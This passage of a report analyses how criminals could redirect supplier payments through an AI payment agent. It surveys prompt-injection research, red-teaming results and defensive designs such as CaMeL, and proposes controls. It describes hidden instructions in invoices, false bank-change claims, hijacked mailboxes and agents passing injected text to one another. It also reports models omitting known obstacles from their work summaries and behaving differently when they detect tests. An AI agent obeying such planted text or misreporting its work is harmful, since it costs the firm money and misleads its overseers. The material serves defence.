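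These suggestions are better suited to stopping a fake superior than a fake supplier. A criminal who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox can send one message to one customer, which won't look like a flood of mail. A purchase order doesn't help when the invoice is genuine. The fictitious organisations would need fictitious suppliers with convincing trading histories to attract this type of criminal. Of the suggestions, a delay before payment is the easiest to apply to the fake supplier, provided someone has told the real supplier about the change. Talos presents its script as something "we can imagine" and offers no measurements of how well its interventions work.

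### Scripts and security models

Companies with a security team may already describe attacks using the Cyber Kill Chain, a model developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven steps in a fixed order. Talos considers it too rigid for many attacks. It is particularly awkward for invoice redirection, because a criminal with a lookalike email address doesn't need to install malicious software or control it remotely, which are two of the seven steps.

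MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and its Attack Flow model joins them into diagrams with branches and loops. Talos finds these diagrams comprehensive but daunting for anyone without technical training. It recommends using crime scripts, which are written in ordinary language, alongside ATT&CK.

The format of a crime script also affects which parts of the crime people notice. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) matches stages of fraud to a version of ATT&CK for the misuse of language models. Its stages are planning, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement and execution, evasion, and scaling. None of them covers collecting and moving the money, which is understandable because the study is about what criminals ask chatbots to do. But a company that used the list for its accounts department would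 have no stage that included the mule or the bank.

A script can include the finance manager, the supplier's credit controller and the mule in the same way as the email server, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to detect a break-in. A security team could sensibly use the script as the main document and attach the relevant ATT&CK techniques to the scene where the criminal takes over the supplier's mailbox.

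### A wholesaler and its agent

At an invented wholesaler of kitchen fittings, an agent has taken over supplier payments from a clerk. It reads supplier email, matches 400 invoices a month to purchase orders and can update suppliers' bank details. It pays invoices below £1,000 without human approval. A finance manager approves the rest from a list that shows each supplier's name, the amount and whether the invoice matches an order.

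Most of the script against the clerk comes from real frauds. Criminals can identify suppliers from published contract awards, according to guidance from NAFN, a British public-sector anti-fraud network. *Mandate fraud*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, describes them telephoning staff to learn an organisation's procedures, then asking by phone or email to update account details. In one case described by An Garda Síochána, the Irish police, a professional firm lost more than €600,000 this way. The money went to mule accounts in Ireland, elsewhere in the EU and in Hong Kong, and the police had recovered over €330,000 by the time they described the case.

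The script against the agent is an inference from what the agent has permission to do. The table uses Cornish's nine scenes.

| Scene | Against the clerk | Against the agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | The criminal identifies a supplier, learns how the wholesaler pays it and arranges a mule account. | He does the same, and may also find out that an agent handles the mail. | **Same**, with some **new** research |
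| 2. Entry | He gets a message to the clerk from a lookalike address or the supplier's hijacked mailbox. | He gets a message or document into the mailbox the agent reads. | **Same** |
| 3. Pre-condition | He waits until the wholesaler owes the supplier money. | He waits for the same thing. | **Same** |
| 4. Instrumental pre-condition | He chooses which employee to deceive and when, such as during a colleague's holiday. | He finds out what the agent accepts as proof, perhaps by trying several messages. | Choosing a person **disappears**; testing the agent is **new** |
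| 5. Instrumental initiation | He asks for payment to a new account, in words that will convince a person. | He makes the same request, and may add text meant to work as an instruction to the agent. | Request is the **same**; prompt injection is **new** |
| 6. Instrumental actualisation | The clerk believes him and changes the bank details, perhaps after a phone call. | The agent changes the bank details. | The clerk's suspicion and phone call **disappear** |
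| 7. Doing | The clerk pays the genuine invoice into the criminal's chosen account. | The agent pays if the invoice is below £1,000. Otherwise the manager approves it. | Payment without a person is **new** |
| 8. Post-condition | The supplier asks for its money, and the clerk investigates. | The supplier asks for its money, and the agent reads the reminder. | The reminder is the **same**; the clerk who would investigate **disappears** |
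| 9. Exit | The mule passes the money on. | The mule passes the money on. | **Same** |

Scene 6 matters more than the £1,000 payment limit suggests, because the wholesaler restricted what the agent can pay but not whose bank details it can change. If a criminal redirects payments meant for a supplier that sends a £40,000 invoice, the manager will see a familiar name, the expected amount and a matching order. The list doesn't show that the account number changed last week. He approves the payment, and the wholesaler loses £40,000 through the agent's mistake.

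The limit doesn't fully contain small losses either, because it applies to each invoice separately, and one change of bank details affects every later invoice from that supplier. If the supplier bills £600 a week and complains only after five payments have gone missing, the wholesaler has lost £3,000 without a person approving anything.

Scene 8 could then prolong the fraud. The reminder arrives in the mailbox that the agent reads, and the wholesaler's records show the invoice as paid. The agent might reasonably reply with the payment date and close the query. A clerk could make the same mistake once, but would probably look into a second complaint from a long-standing supplier. How long an agent would keep sending such replies depends on whether the firm has told it to pass these complaints to a person.

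In scene 4, the agent may give the criminal more attempts than a clerk would. A clerk who receives three odd requests about the same supplier in one week will probably mention them to someone. An agent that handles each email separately may treat the third request as if it were the first, so the criminal can vary his approach until something works. The agent may also tell him in its replies what was missing from his last attempt.

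The last step, moving the money, is almost unchanged. The payment must still reach an account, and someone must still get the money out before the bank freezes it. A Royal United Services Institute study republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that stolen funds sometimes stay in a mule's account for no more than 15 minutes. If the agent pays at two in the morning, the money may have left the mule's account before anyone at the wholesaler wakes up.

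### Testing the script

A script can look convincing and still leave out something important. Dehghanniri showed 21 people security camera footage of the same armed robbery and asked each of them to write a script of it. All the scripts had some information on the main stages, but some were much more complete than others. If scripts of a robbery that people have just watched differ this much, two analysts' scripts of a fraud that neither has seen are likely to differ too. The wholesaler should have at least two people, ideally one from finance and one who understands the agent, write the script separately and then compare the results.

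In 2013 the crime scientist Hervé Borrion listed twelve criteria for judging a script, and Dehghanniri discusses three of them in detail: completeness, parsimony and traceability. A script is complete if it includes whatever significantly affects the likelihood or consequences of the crime. Dehghanniri applies this criterion to an earlier script, by Robert Willison, in which an employee creates a false customer account and authorises fictitious invoices. All nine steps in Willison's script are the employee's actions. Dehghanniri adds a step in which the company asks both the issuer and the manager to confirm each new invoice, which they can do only after at least one working day. This gives the company another point at which to intervene, which a script that followed only the offender would miss. The supplier's reminder in the wholesaler's script was also found by looking beyond the offender's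 actions.

Parsimony means leaving out what doesn't matter. Dehghanniri would delete Willison's step of closing the application, since the next step is logging out of the computer and no preventive measure depends on separating the two. The wholesaler's script could likewise merge scenes 2 and 5 if the criminal makes the request in his first message. The scenes are worth separating if he first hijacks the supplier's mailbox and reads its correspondence for a month.

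Traceability means that a reader can connect each piece of information to the purpose of the script. Dehghanniri asks why the car thief's script specifies an older Cortina. The model might have been common or easy to steal, and these two reasons would call for different measures. The wholesaler's £1,000 limit is traceable because it determines whether a person sees the payment.

Knowing what a script is for can also distort it. In another experiment, Dehghanniri told three groups different things about how their scripts of a bank card theft would be used. People tended to select details they thought relevant to that use and ignore others. A company that writes a script to choose its agent's settings may therefore say very little about mules or how the criminal got into the supplier's mailbox.

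Borrion's list also includes uncertainty. This is the wholesaler's biggest problem, so its script should state the evidence for each entry. The entries on finding suppliers, requesting changes and using mules are based on real cases of fraud against people, and the entry on prompt injection is based on controlled tests of agents. The entry on polite replies to the supplier's reminders is a guess about how this particular agent would behave. The wholesaler could check that guess in an afternoon with a dummy supplier.

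Software can help write scripts when there are many cases. Lwin Tun and Birks used software to group similar stories from a Singaporean scam-reporting site and put the typical actions in order. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) trained language models on 22,712 examples to infer the script behind a scam, and in a simulated phone scam the system made users significantly more suspicious than control groups. Neither method can make up for the shortage of known frauds against payment agents. A model trained on how criminals deceive people may well produce a fluent script for deceiving an agent, but that would not be evidence that anyone commits the crime that way.

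Cornish warned that accounts of hypothetical crimes lack the detail, improvisation and mistakes of real ones. The hypothetical criminal in the table learns about the agent, tests it and perhaps writes hidden instructions for it. A real one might instead send the same email he has sent to clerks for years, and never find out that an agent read it. Scene 4 would then disappear, and the wholesaler could spend a lot of money looking for hidden text while losing payments to ordinary fraudulent requests.

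## Finding what makes the agent exploitable

The wholesaler's script shows where its agent could fail, but not how easily or why. The reason matters, because three different weaknesses can produce the same entry in the company's records. Suppose those records now list a criminal's bank account for the supplier that sends £40,000 invoices. The agent may have obeyed hidden instructions in a PDF. It may have accepted a false claim that the supplier had changed banks, made in an ordinary, polite email from a lookalike address. Or the criminal may have hijacked the supplier's own mailbox and sent that email from there.

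Fixing one of these may not fix the others. A model that ignores all hidden instructions is no safer against the two emails, which don't contain any. Checking the sender's address catches the lookalike address but not the hijacked mailbox. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file should catch all three, unless the hidden text causes the agent to conclude that somebody has already made the call.

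### The agent as a target

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of text. For the wholesaler's agent, that sequence includes the company's rules, the supplier's email and the text of the attached invoice. Developers label each part and train the model to give the company's rules priority, but the training creates only a strong tendency, so the model may sometimes follow an instruction in the invoice instead. Older accounting software doesn't have this problem because it treats anything in the supplier name field as a name, even if somebody types an instruction there. A clerk also reads both the rules and the invoice, but she knows that a sentence on an invoice comes from whoever sent it.

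The agent can also act on what it reads. A chatbot that obeyed the same hidden text would give a wrong answer, and someone might notice before any money moved. The wholesaler's agent can pay small invoices and edit bank details. A company could easily overlook the danger of letting it edit bank details, because editing a record doesn't look like spending money.

The agent works at all hours, so the criminal can commit the fraud when it suits his money mule or when the finance manager is unlikely to be looking.

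Companies that buy the same agent get much the same behaviour from it, unlike companies that hire clerks, who differ in temperament and experience even in the same job. A fraud group could buy the agent too, set up a pretend company and practise on it in private, where failed attempts would alarm nobody. It could then try whatever worked on the product's other customers. Some of these attempts would fail because companies' rules and records differ, but the group would still start with a good idea of what the agent accepts.

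The agent may also lack context. A clerk might know that the credit controller whose name is on the email left in March, or that the supplier's owner has complained for years about how hard it is to change banks. The agent has only what the company's systems contain. But it could search ten years of correspondence with that supplier before making a payment, which no clerk has time to do.

Some of the agent's other properties favour the company. A busy clerk who has to phone about every change of bank details will eventually skip a call, usually because the previous changes were all genuine. Software can make the check every time, but this depends on where the company puts the rule. The agent can't get round the rule if the payment system blocks new details until it has a record of the call. But if the rule is only in the agent's instructions, the agent reads it in the same stream of text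 as the criminal's invoice, and the invoice could persuade it to skip the call.

The agent also has no career to protect. A message saying that the chief executive is in a meeting and needs an invoice paid by noon works on clerks partly because annoying a chief executive can hurt their careers. A company can set up its agent to disregard urgency or to pass urgent requests to a person.

Finally, the company has the agent's logs, which are a better record than its own summaries. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety tests of the two models, reports that both were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. If an agent phoned a supplier, got no answer and left this out of its summary, the finance manager would have no reason to look further.

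### Hidden instructions

Researchers have tested this weakness far more than the other two. AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024, gave agents simulated tasks, including banking, and hid instructions in the data the agents read. The models in those early tests are long out of date, and later experiments have been much larger.

The largest public competition in attacking AI agents took place between 8 March and 6 April 2025, on a platform run by Gray Swan AI, a company that holds contests in breaking AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute was a sponsor and helped coordinate the judging. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models from eight developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design and results.

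The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent and a violation for participants to cause. In one, the agent sold medicines and was instructed not to charge more than $35 a vial for insulin. Participants had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more each. An AI judge assessed each attempt first, and participants could appeal its decision to human experts.

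Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers' main measure was the share of sessions in which an attack succeeded, which was 12.7%. Participants who gave their instructions to the agent directly succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for those who planted them in material the agent read, such as a document or a log entry. When the aim was to make the agent take a forbidden action with its tools, direct instructions succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and planted ones in 36.8%.

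The last of these figures is the most relevant to payment fraud, since a criminal who sends an invoice is planting text in material the agent reads. Written rules alone also offered little protection, as all 22 models repeatedly broke clear instructions about what not to do.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attempt produced 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them on most models. These rates are much higher than 3.4% because the researchers had discarded the attacks that didn't work, as a fraud group would.

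Attacks often worked on models other than the one they were written for, especially on models from the same developer. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. This supports the worry about private practice, although participants transferred attacks between models in simulated jobs, not between companies' real payment systems.

Models released in 2026 have done much better. The table gives results that developers published in their system cards, which describe their tests of a model. The figures for Anthropic's Claude models come from The Decoder, a technology news site, and those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Cross gave the GPT-6 Sol results as successes, but the table shows them as failures.

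| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios with a web browser | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions in outside material | 2.87% |
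| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions given directly | 0.01% |

Only the four Gray Swan results are directly comparable. They show that Anthropic cut attackers' success rate by almost two thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6's system card showed persistent attackers succeeding more than half the time, which is worse still, though the test was different. The competition's organisers found in 2025 that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Developers have since clearly improved on this problem, but OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

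The GPT-6 Sol results show the same pattern as the competition. The model almost never failed when the instructions came directly (a 99.99% score), but it failed about once in 35 tests when they came in outside material. The 99.99% score is close to irrelevant for a company whose agent mostly reads other people's invoices.

Newer models have already replaced these. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. A buyer shouldn't assume that a later version has a lower injection rate. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had to adjust how the GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Robustness can therefore fall from one version to the next, but a jailbreak is an attempt by the user to talk a model out of its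 developer's restrictions, so the finding doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse at handling a supplier's PDF.

Hidden instructions have also worked on a commercial product. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work documents and email. Researchers showed that outside text could make Copilot leak data without the user doing anything. An agent that reads supplier email has the same exposure and can also move money.

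### False claims

A supplier that has changed banks will write to say so and give the new account number. A criminal can send the same email. It contains no hidden text for a filter to find, and it is normal for a supplier to ask for new details to go on file. A model could score 100% on every test in the table and still accept the criminal's email.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested false claims and injected instructions separately. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents bought restaurant meals or contractors' services for customers, and other agents represented the businesses. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each buying agent had to find a business that met all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price.

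The researchers tested manipulation by rewriting a business's description of itself in five ways. One version contained false claims of awards and certificates, another described reviews and satisfied customers that didn't exist, and a third was meant to frighten buyers away from competitors. The other two contained injected instructions, one mild and one written as an emergency. The researchers ran each experiment five times and measured how many of three possible payments the dishonest business received.

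Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted the false claims well, and the dishonest business usually averaged less than one payment. With Gemini, however, it averaged 1.6 payments in the restaurant market when the description contained the emergency instructions. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did badly. They often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when given injected instructions, and ordinary lies also increased the payments it received. Fake credentials and reviews worked particularly well on the two smaller models.

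Gemini's results are a good reason to test the two weaknesses separately, because a company that had tried only the fake awards would have thought the model fairly safe. The results are less useful for predicting how a payment agent would respond to a false change of bank details. A buying agent can discount a restaurant's claims about itself and compare its menu with another restaurant's, but the payment agent has only one supplier's email and two account numbers to choose between. If it is sceptical of everything suppliers write, it will also reject genuine changes of bank details.

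Another result may be more relevant to payments. When several businesses made offers, every model strongly favoured the first to arrive, which won between 60% and 100% of the time. The third offer almost never won. Sonnet 4.5, the model that ignored the lies, took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues think the agents were settling for the first acceptable offer without really comparing them. A payment agent with this habit might decide that a familiar letterhead and a correct invoice number were enough, and never look for evidence against the change.

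Giving the agent more to read may not fix this. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to one hundred, customers in the larger restaurant market did worse. Their total benefit, the value of what they got minus what they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. So a company that connects its agent to ten years of supplier correspondence can't assume that the agent will use it well. These are all 2025 models, and current ones may search more carefully, but relying on that without checking would be unwise.

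Neither the competition nor the market experiment gave the same task to people, so we can't tell from either whether an agent is easier to deceive than the clerk it replaces. Clerks accept false bank details often enough to keep business email compromise profitable. The email alone doesn't contain enough information for a clerk or an agent to tell whether the details are genuine, so the remedy has to bring in evidence from elsewhere, such as a phone call to the supplier.

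### Hijacked accounts

In August 2026 Barracuda, a company that sells email security, demonstrated in a controlled exercise how a criminal could use one employee's hijacked account and an AI assistant to steal about a quarter of a million dollars (*AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*, 2026). The assistant was Microsoft Copilot, according to Underhill's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a report from the security conference where Barracuda presented the work.

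The attackers used the employee's account to reach the chief executive's. According to Cyber Daily, the assistant then found a pending payment of US$247,500 in the chief executive's email. The attackers drafted a request asking finance staff to change the destination account before the payment went out. The request came from the chief executive's real mailbox, referred to a real transaction and matched their way of writing. The attackers also hid the evidence, partly with forwarding rules in the mailbox.

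Copilot searched the mailbox for someone who had logged in as the mailbox's owner, and Microsoft built it to run such searches for the logged-in user. Nobody had to trick it with hidden instructions or a false claim, so neither better resistance to prompt injection nor a check on the sender's address would have made a difference.

The demonstration has limited bearing on payment agents. The attackers asked people to change the account, and used Copilot to help find the money and write to those people. The case is closer to a crime *with* AI, except that the AI belonged to the victim. A demonstration also can't show how often such attacks succeed, and Barracuda has a product to sell to people worried about them. Its most credible finding is that Copilot can save criminals time, because they can ask it to find a large upcoming payment instead of reading months of email.

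If an AI agent replaced the finance staff in this story, it would receive the same request with the same correct details, and a faster or more obedient agent would only change the account sooner.

If the criminal controls the supplier's email account, he can answer any email from the wholesaler asking the supplier to confirm the change. He can also delete the notice sent to the supplier's previous contact address, because that is probably the address he is using. A two-day delay won't help if he is the only one who gets the warning.

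Access to an account inside the wholesaler would be more dangerous. If the finance manager approves large payments by replying to an email, a criminal in his mailbox can approve the £40,000 invoice himself. If the agent takes its rules from the manager's messages, the criminal can ask it to raise the £1,000 limit. The agent would then be following its instructions, and the log would record the manager as their source. The remedy is to require that changes to the agent's rules, as well as to bank details, be confirmed through a channel that can't be reached from the mailbox.

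### From a test score to a loss

A 2% success rate for attacks is better than 27%, but a criminal who sends the same invoice to a thousand companies would still rob about twenty of them. He loses little when an attempt fails, and he can usually try again.

The loss also depends on the size of each successful fraud. Suppose the wholesaler receives ten fraudulent requests a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs £40,000. Its expected loss is £8,000 a year, perhaps more than it would cost to phone every supplier that changes its bank details. Yet it would lose nothing in about four years out of five. The finance manager could see no fraud for several years and reasonably, but perhaps wrongly, conclude that phoning suppliers would be a waste of time.

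Attacks on the wholesaler's agent could succeed much less often than attacks in a laboratory test. Participants in the 2025 competition got immediate feedback on every attempt, while a criminal may hear nothing for days. They also won by making an agent break a rule, but a criminal needs the money to reach an account he can empty. His request may fail because the supplier has no unpaid invoices that week, or because the bank notices the wrong account name.

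But the rates can be multiplied together only if the checks work independently. Suppose the agent accepts 2% of fraudulent changes and the finance manager, when tested on random errors, catches half of them. His approval list doesn't show that the account number has changed, so he would catch almost none of the fraudulent changes that got past the agent, and the combined rate would stay near 2% rather than fall to 1%.

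Other differences could make the real rate higher. The zero in the table comes from Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, but a company may buy an agent from another supplier that uses a cheaper model and different safeguards. Even for the setup Anthropic tested, 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a small risk. If the true rate were 2%, the attacks would still fail in all 129 scenarios about 7% of the time.

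Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which was already highly aware, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. Tests of payment agents could overstate or understate how exploitable the agents are, even if the model has no bad intentions. For example, an invented invoice with an absurd supplier name might look more suspicious than a real fraudster's invoice.

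The wholesaler can learn more about its own risk by testing a copy of its agent, connected to a dummy supplier and an empty bank account. It should send the copy hidden instructions, plain false claims from a lookalike address, and requests from the dummy supplier's genuine mailbox, and keep the results for each type separate. For each request, it should record whether the bank details changed and, if not, which check prevented the change. The tests should use invoices that look like those the wholesaler normally receives.

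Such a test will find serious weaknesses but not small ones. An agent that accepts one false claim in ten would still refuse twenty in a row about one time in eight. A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. If a polite email from a lookalike address persuades the agent to change the bank details on the first attempt, the wholesaler should fix that before it spends anything looking for hidden text.

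## Choosing measures that remove the opportunity

The wholesaler should first remove the agent's permission to edit bank details. It bought the agent to match invoices with orders and pay suppliers, and the agent can do both without that permission. A criminal who completely fools the agent then still can't redirect a payment, and has to fool whoever makes the changes in its place.

He may manage that, so the rest of the script needs measures too. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* illustrates the standard list of techniques with steering locks, entry phones and other defences against physical crime. Twelve of the techniques can sensibly be adapted to the wholesaler's process. In the last column of the table, "all three" means hidden instructions, false claims and hijacked accounts.

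| Aim | Technique | Measure | Scene | Weakness addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets | Keep suppliers' text apart from decisions about actions | 5 | Hidden instructions |
| | Control access | Change bank details only after a phone call, logged where the agent can't write | 6 | All three |
| | Screen exits | Check the payee's name before the money leaves | 7 | All three, if the names differ |
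| | Control tools | Ignore emails that ask for changes to the agent's rules or limits | 6, 7 | Hidden instructions, hijacked accounts |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship | Tell a second contact at the supplier about each change, and hold the first payment | 7 | All three |
| | Reduce anonymity | Require invoices signed with the supplier's digital key | 5 | All three, if the key isn't in the mailbox |
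| | Use place managers | Send every complaint about a missing payment to a person | 8 | All three |
| | Strengthen formal surveillance | Add decoy suppliers and count failed requests | 1, 4 | Hidden instructions, false claims |
| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets | Give no reasons when refusing a request | 4 | Hidden instructions, false claims |
| | Deny benefits | Cap unattended payments per payment, per account and per day | 7 | All three |
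| Reduce provocations | Discourage imitation | Install the vendor's fixes soon after a known attack | 5 | Hidden instructions |
| Remove excuses | Assist compliance | Give suppliers a simple form for genuine changes | 6 | False claims |

Scenes 2, 3 and 9 have no row in the table because the wholesaler cannot prevent them. In scene 2 the criminal gets a message into the inbox, which has to stay open to suppliers. In scene 3 he waits until the wholesaler owes a supplier money, and it will always have suppliers to pay. In scene 9 the mule passes the money on, and by then only the banks can stop it.

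Most of the thirteen missing techniques depend on a crowd, a person's temper or a physical object. Soothing music and separate enclosures for rival football fans have no equivalent for a fraud group in another country. Natural surveillance relies on passers-by, which an inbox doesn't have. Property marking works on cattle and car parts but not on money, because pounds are interchangeable. Disrupting markets would mean attacking the trade in mule accounts, which a seller of kitchen fittings cannot do. Hartel and Junger found a similar gap in computer security. Among the measures mentioned most often in their seven reviews, the only one classified under provocation was patching software quickly, on the grounds that hackers copy each other's methods.

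### Who may change an account number

The agent can still do the paperwork for a change of bank details. When a request arrives, it enters the new account number in a waiting field that the payment system can't pay from. An employee phones the supplier on the number in the original contract, or on one that an earlier call confirmed. She asks which account the wholesaler should pay, rather than reading the number out, because a distracted person might simply say yes. She then compares the answer with the number in the waiting field. The payment system starts using the new account only after she has recorded the call under her own login.

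The agent must have no access to that record, or hidden text in an invoice could make it log a call that nobody made.

The supplier's phone number needs the same protection as its account number. Otherwise a criminal can write in March to say the supplier has moved offices and has a new phone number, then write in April about a new bank account, and the wholesaler will phone the criminal to check. If a supplier's number really has changed, the employee should try another known contact or write to the company's registered address.

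Hartel and Junger describe a comparable idea in cryptography, where a system splits a decryption key into shares and decrypts only when enough of them are present. Here the request is one share and the phone call is the other, so someone who controls the mailbox has only the first.

The phone check can still fail if the criminal has an accomplice in the supplier's office or the employee records a call she never made. The wholesaler can catch an invented call by comparing her entries with the phone system's log.

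If 40 suppliers a year really change banks and each call takes fifteen minutes, the wholesaler spends only ten hours a year on calls. In the earlier example, the wholesaler lost an average of £8,000 a year because its agent accepted 2% of fraudulent requests.

### A delay that somebody can use

A delay before the first payment to a new account helps only if the wholesaler uses the time to tell someone who can object. The real supplier may not ask about the missing payment for weeks, so two days could pass without anyone noticing the fraud.

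The notice should go to someone other than the person who answered the phone, and not to the mailbox that sent the request. A text message to the supplier's owner would do. If the same dishonest bookkeeper received both the phone call and the notice, the wholesaler would effectively have only one check.

The two-day delay should start from the phone call, not from the payment's due date. A supplier that reports its new account three weeks before its next payment is then still paid on time. A criminal can also make the request early so that the delay ends before the payment is due, but the real supplier then has three weeks to read the text message.

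### What a limit is worth

Payment limits matter when all the earlier measures have failed. Suppose a criminal has redirected payments meant for several small suppliers, and the agent pays 30 of their invoices at £999 each. The wholesaler loses £29,970, possibly in one night, and no payment has broken the £1,000 rule. Because invoice redirection relies on real debts, the criminal needs 30 of them, but that isn't many for a company that receives 400 invoices a month.

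Adding a cap of £3,000 a day on all unattended payments to new payees would let the agent make three of the payments, worth £2,997, and leave the other 27 waiting for a person. If the finance manager looks at the queue the next morning, he sees 27 payments to recently changed accounts, and the loss stays below £3,000. If nobody looks and the agent pays three more each day, all the money is gone in ten days. The cap delays the payments, so its value depends on how soon somebody checks the queue.

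The wording of the cap matters as much as the figure. A "new payee" has to mean a new account number, because in invoice redirection the criminal's account is new but the supplier's name may have been on file for years. The cap has to apply to the combined total paid to all new accounts, or a criminal with ten of them can take £30,000 a day. It should also apply to any 24-hour period rather than each calendar day, or the agent could pay £2,997 just before midnight and the same again just after.

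A separate limit for each account reduces the loss from slower thefts. In the earlier example, five missing payments of £600 cost the wholesaler £3,000. With a £1,500 limit on each new account, the agent could make two payments and would have to refer the third, so the loss would be £1,200.

These limits should stay in place until the supplier's second contact confirms that a payment has arrived, because a criminal will find that confirmation hard to arrange. If the limits expired after a fixed period, a patient criminal would wait.

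### Keeping suppliers' text away from decisions

Hidden instructions could exploit permissions other than the one to edit bank details, and some companies will want to keep that one. They can redesign the agent so that outside text can't determine its actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains the best-known design, CaMeL, which divides the work between two language models. One receives only trusted instructions and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The other processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

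At the wholesaler, the program might read the amount on each invoice, find the order, compare the two and pay the account on file. A hidden sentence in the invoice reaches only the model that reads the invoice. It could make that model report the wrong amount, which the comparison with the order should catch, but it can't add a step that changes the bank details.

CaMeL's protection depends heavily on which steps are already in the program. If one of them is "when a supplier sends new bank details, update the record", a false message with new details is enough to trigger it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because the text selects an existing path through the program rather than creating a new one. CaMeL can also enforce rules about data, such as requiring that the account number in a payment come from the supplier record and never from an email. The researchers left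 such rules out of their experiments because any particular choice would have been arbitrary, so their results show only how well the design prevents added steps.

The researchers also found that the protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. In one experiment, three agents, each running CaMeL, were asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the text as data. But the coordinator then pasted its summary into a message to the agent that sends notifications, which took the whole message as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. A company with one agent for reading mail and another for payments could have the same problem. The researchers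 propose passing outside data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model can't read.

On the researchers' adapted version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and never with the separate channel. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for nearly all of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added defenses, so a company that already uses a strong model might gain less from them. However, the researchers warn that attacks tailored to the model could succeed more often.

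Measures that remove the opportunity can also keep the agent from finishing its work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences, including other designs that restrict an agent's actions and filters that look for suspicious text. The table combines these results with those of Peters-Gill and colleagues. The tests and models differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Defence | How it works | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
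|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, average of five models | Plans before reading untrusted text | Down 21.6 points |
| CaMeL, two strongest models | The same | Down 13.4 points |
| CaMeL with a separate data channel | Also protects messages between agents | Down a further 3.2 points on average |
| DRIFT | Plans the steps, then judges any departure from them | Down 18 to 25 points on two models |
| Progent | Restricts what each tool may do | Down by up to 7 points |
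| ROPE | Checks that sensitive values come from the user | Down by up to 7 points |
| PIGuard and ProtectAI | Filter out text that looks like an attack | Down by a quarter to a half |

If the wholesaler's agent completed 13.4 percentage points fewer invoices, a person would have to handle about 54 of the 400 it receives each month. At five minutes each, that would take four and a half hours a month. The total might well be lower, because paying invoices is more repetitive than the tests. But the estimate assumes that the agent reports its failures, and an invoice it skipped without reporting would take more than five minutes to deal with.

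A later design, described in *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), reduces this problem by telling the agent what it did wrong. The software checks each action just before it happens, using rules about where the action's data came from. In one shopping test, the agent had to reorder a shirt, and an advertisement contained a hidden instruction to buy diet pills too. The rule allowed only products from the customer's order history, so the software blocked the pills, sent the agent an explanation and the permitted sources, and let it try again. Across four sets of tests, attack success fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, and task success rose by up to 12.7%.

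CaMeL needed rules for each kind of task, which the researchers produced partly with AI and partly by hand, and a wrong rule would give no protection. The wholesaler has an easier task because its most important rule is to pay only account numbers that an employee has confirmed by phone. Its payment system can enforce that rule whatever the agent's design. It would be odd for the wholesaler to buy CaMeL before adding this check on bank details.

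Clear instructions also help. Ma and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded more often when the user let outside text decide what to do, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". An agent told to deal with whatever is in the supplier inbox is in a similar position.

### Signed payment mandates

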